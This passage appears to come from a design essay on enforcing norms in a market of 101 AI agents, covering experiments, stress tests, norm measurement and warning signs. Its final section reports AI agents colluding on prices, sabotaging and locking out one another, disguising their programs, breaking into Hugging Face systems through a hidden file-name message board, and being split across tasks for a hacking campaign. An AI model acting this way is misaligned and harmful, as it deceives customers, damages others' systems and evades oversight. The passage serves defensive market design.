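The last three arms should use the same reviewer and inspect the same share of deliveries, so that differences in detection can't explain the results. The fourth arm adds both fines and checks on the reviewer. A fifth arm, with fines but no checks, would separate their effects.

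The main outcome should be the share of deliveries that meet the promise, as measured by a check that neither the agents nor the reviewer can see. The designer should also measure what honest agents earn after fines and fees, because compliance can rise while honest agents become worse off.

**The unit of analysis is the population of agents in a market.** These 101 agents affect each other, because one cheat can change how all of them behave if others copy it. Twenty markets per arm therefore provide 20 independent results, not 2,020.

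Suppose compliance varies between populations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 populations per arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

√(20²/20 + 20²/20) ≈ 6.3 points.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way. A real difference must be about 18 points to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 63 populations per arm. If compliance were around 50 per cent and the designer wrongly treated all 2,020 agents as independent, the standard error would appear to be only 1.6 points, and chance differences could be mistaken for real ones.

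Matched populations make the test more precise. For each matched set, the designer can start one market in each arm with the same models, instructions and sequence of jobs, then compare the markets within the set. If results within a set correlate at 0.5, the standard error falls to about 4.5 points. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did something similar by treating each of their six combinations of models as one unit. The governance graph reduced collusion in all six. If the graph had no effect, all six would change in the same direction by chance about once in 32 times.

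### Four stress tests

A scheme that works under normal conditions may fail when the population changes. Because software can be copied, the designer can save each market once its behaviour has settled and run several copies from that point. One copy continues undisturbed, and each of the others undergoes one of these tests.

The test should include violators, and their share should rise in steps, as it did in Ng and Shen's simulation, until honest agents would earn more by leaving. Some violators should adapt to the scheme. Ng and Shen wrote six successive sets of instructions for saboteurs, and the most damaging set lowered honest agents' utility under mediation by 13 per cent. Those saboteurs cited a real trade and then made a false claim about the trader's motives, which nobody could check. They also flooded honest agents with trade offers. In the first 50 rounds after the saboteurs joined,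 trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

**One test adds agents who never sanction.** They deliver what they promise but trade normally with listed violators. If a public record is the only deterrent to cheating, it should stop working once half of the agents ignore it. Under the full specification, compliance should hardly change, because the market itself collects the fine. If compliance does fall, the fine is probably too small or the reviewer misses too many violations.

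The designer should test the scheme by removing the reviewer, once with an announcement and once without. If compliance falls only after the announcement, the agents were responding to the threat of review. If compliance stays high in both cases, the test has to run long enough for agents to notice that violations go unpunished.

**The designer introduces a new kind of violation.** For example, an agent could deliver good work and then sell the client's data, which no rule forbids by name. The designer measures how long it takes for someone to complain, for a reviewer to rule on the case, and for the violation to stop being profitable.

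An agent can also commit a new violation by exploiting the exact wording of a rule. Ng and Shen's governance program reacted when an agent defected in more than 40 per cent of its trades over five rounds, or three times against the same partner. An agent that cheated two different partners in every five trades would have stayed just within both limits.

### Whether the agents share a norm

High compliance shows that a scheme works, but agents can behave alike without expecting anything of each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. They ran the same model in the same situation, and no norm required that name. Similarly, all 101 agents might deliver honestly because they fear a fine, copy each other, or run a model that happens to be honest, and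 their behavior wouldn't reveal which until something changed.

In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) measure two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is what an agent thinks others do, and a normative expectation is what it thinks they ought to do. An agent that expected 95 per cent of its partners to deliver but saw nothing wrong with cheating would have the empirical expectation but not the normative one.

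In one experiment, 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four and could contribute up to 10 tokens in each of 20 rounds. After each round, the agents privately reported their empirical expectations, about what agents would contribute, and their normative expectations, about what agents should contribute. Among agents that also discussed their plans, the spread of empirical expectations fell from 0.85 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. The spread of normative expectations fell from 1.01 to 0.32, so the agents agreed less about what they should contribute than about what they would contribute.

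The reports also helped to predict behaviour. An agent raised its next contribution by about 0.21 tokens for every token by which its normative expectation exceeded its contribution, and the figure for empirical expectations was 0.17. But normative expectations had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini, which often reported none.

Asking agents about their expectations raised average contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens in all four models, perhaps partly because later prompts reminded agents of their answers. A designer can avoid this effect by questioning a temporary copy of each agent and then deleting the copy.

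Since a norm also requires sanctions, the copy should answer three questions:

1. What share of agents will deliver what they promise?
2. What should an agent do when it could cheat safely, and what do the others think it should do?
3. What will happen to an agent that cheats?

The designer can compare the third answer with the actual response to planted violations. Agents that expect a sanction nobody would impose may comply for now, but the first unpunished violation could change their minds.

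The expectations also have to survive disruption. Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of the 12 agents with others that expected only half the usual contribution. When the swap came after 20 rounds, the newcomers' contributions almost matched the others' within five rounds, but when it came after 10, a gap remained. Expectations and behaviour recovered at different speeds, so testers who track only one of them can conclude too early that the group has recovered.

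Another useful test is to replace agents gradually. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that assume others share a set of rules and infer those rules from what others do. Norms survived as newcomers replaced experienced agents. However, these agents had a built-in motive to follow any norm they believed the others shared. Newcomers to an open market may learn the norm just as well and still break it.

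### Silly rules as a test of enforcement

When almost everyone complies, agents rarely see what happens to a violator. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) argues that this is one reason societies have "silly rules", which directly harm nobody when broken. Among the Awá people of Brazil, for example, men use only dark feathers on their arrows, and the one man who uses bright feathers is mocked. The reaction to a harmless violation gives members evidence about whether their group still enforces its rules.

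In this model, agents meet in pairs, a possible victim and a bystander. Some bystanders always punish violations and others never do. An outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Belonging to the group is worthwhile if more than half of its members are punishers, but members can only estimate that share from what they see.

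Silly rules improve the estimate of the share of members who are punishers by adding more encounters to observe. If the true share is 60 per cent, an estimate from ten encounters under important rules has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Adding nine encounters under silly rules for each important one brings the total to 100 and reduces the error to about 5 points.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 whose members had suddenly lost confidence in enforcement, although 60 per cent were still punishers. When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived, with 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When the share of punishers had actually dropped to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules dissolved sooner, which was the better outcome because membership now left people worse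 off.

Enforcing the rules must take few resources, since punishers in the model give up some payoff in every encounter to signal their readiness to punish. With 60 per cent punishers, membership is worth about 0.1 per important encounter. If there are nine silly encounters for each important one, each signal can therefore reduce a punisher's payoff by no more than about 0.01. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when each signal reduced the payoff by 0.02.

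The 101-agent market could require every delivery to begin with the order number in a fixed format. The designer could then plant deliveries without the number and count how many lead to a report, a verdict and a token fine. If the rate drops from 95 to 60 per cent, some part of the process has stopped working, and the designer learns this before a valuable job goes wrong. The model assumes that a punisher enforces every rule, but a real reviewer may catch every missing number and still overlook poor work, so the market also needs planted jobs that test the reviewer's judgement.

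In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that silly rules also help by letting agents practise enforcement. Eight agents at a time moved around a simulated landscape and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. The agents learned by trial and error and could not easily tell which berry had harmed them.

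Köster and colleagues compared a condition with no rules to two with taboos. In the second condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. Any agent that punished a marked agent took 35 points from it and gained 15. The third condition added a taboo on a harmless berry. The poisonous-berry taboo improved overall returns, and adding the harmless-berry taboo improved them further. Agents can use the same skills to punish any violation, so the extra taboo gave them more practice. Better enforcement then made it easier to learn to avoid the poisonous berry.

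An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found better outcomes in the middle stages of learning, so the advantage may be temporary. The environment also marked every violator correctly and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would enforce a rule when doing so reduced their own reward. Language models have already learned a great deal about rules and punishment from their training data, so they may gain less from practice than agents trained from scratch.

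### Signs of failure in operation

Once the market is running, the designer can watch for several warning signs. Each has more than one possible explanation, so the last column lists a suggested check.

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Fines fall, but hidden checks find as many violations as before** | The reviewer has become careless or corrupt, or agents have learned what it looks for | Plant new kinds of violations |
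| **Many agents stay just below a limit** | They are exploiting the wording of a rule | Move the limit in a copy of the market |
| **Compliance rises while trade falls** | Honest agents are leaving, or the procedure takes too much effort | Ask what departing agents earned after fees |
| **A few agents file most complaints, mainly against competitors** | They are abusing the reporting system | Review a random sample of their complaints |
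| **Many agents change their behaviour at the same moment** | They share a model or a hidden channel | Compare their models, recent inputs and messages |
| **Competing sellers charge exactly the same price** | They are colluding | Compare prices with costs |

The last sign appeared in Anthropic's experiments, where three to eight agents sold the same product and tried to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. A public record can therefore help agents coordinate against their customers, so a market should publish only what partners need.

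In another experiment, Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same software project and left them alone for four hours. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, then shut down one another's programs and locked one another out. Some disguised their own programs as a rival's. Reviewers relying on a log that identifies programs by the names they give themselves would blame the wrong agent, so the market should require agents to sign each action cryptographically. But with Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the test, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although some of these agents had locked out the others first.

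Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes similar behaviour outside such experiments. During cybersecurity tests, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used file names in an internal software tool as a hidden message board for sharing attack methods. One agent justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing the same. No public evidence shows that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others. OpenAI once cleared the message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

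OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident does not show whether monitoring would have stopped the attack. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced one another. But the case is a good reason not to rely on agents to report their peers. A market's log should also cover anything agents can write to, even if nobody intended it for messages.

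A reviewer that sees only one job at a time can miss a violation spread over many. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group split its attack into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Reviewers in the 101-agent market therefore need a way to connect jobs from the same client.
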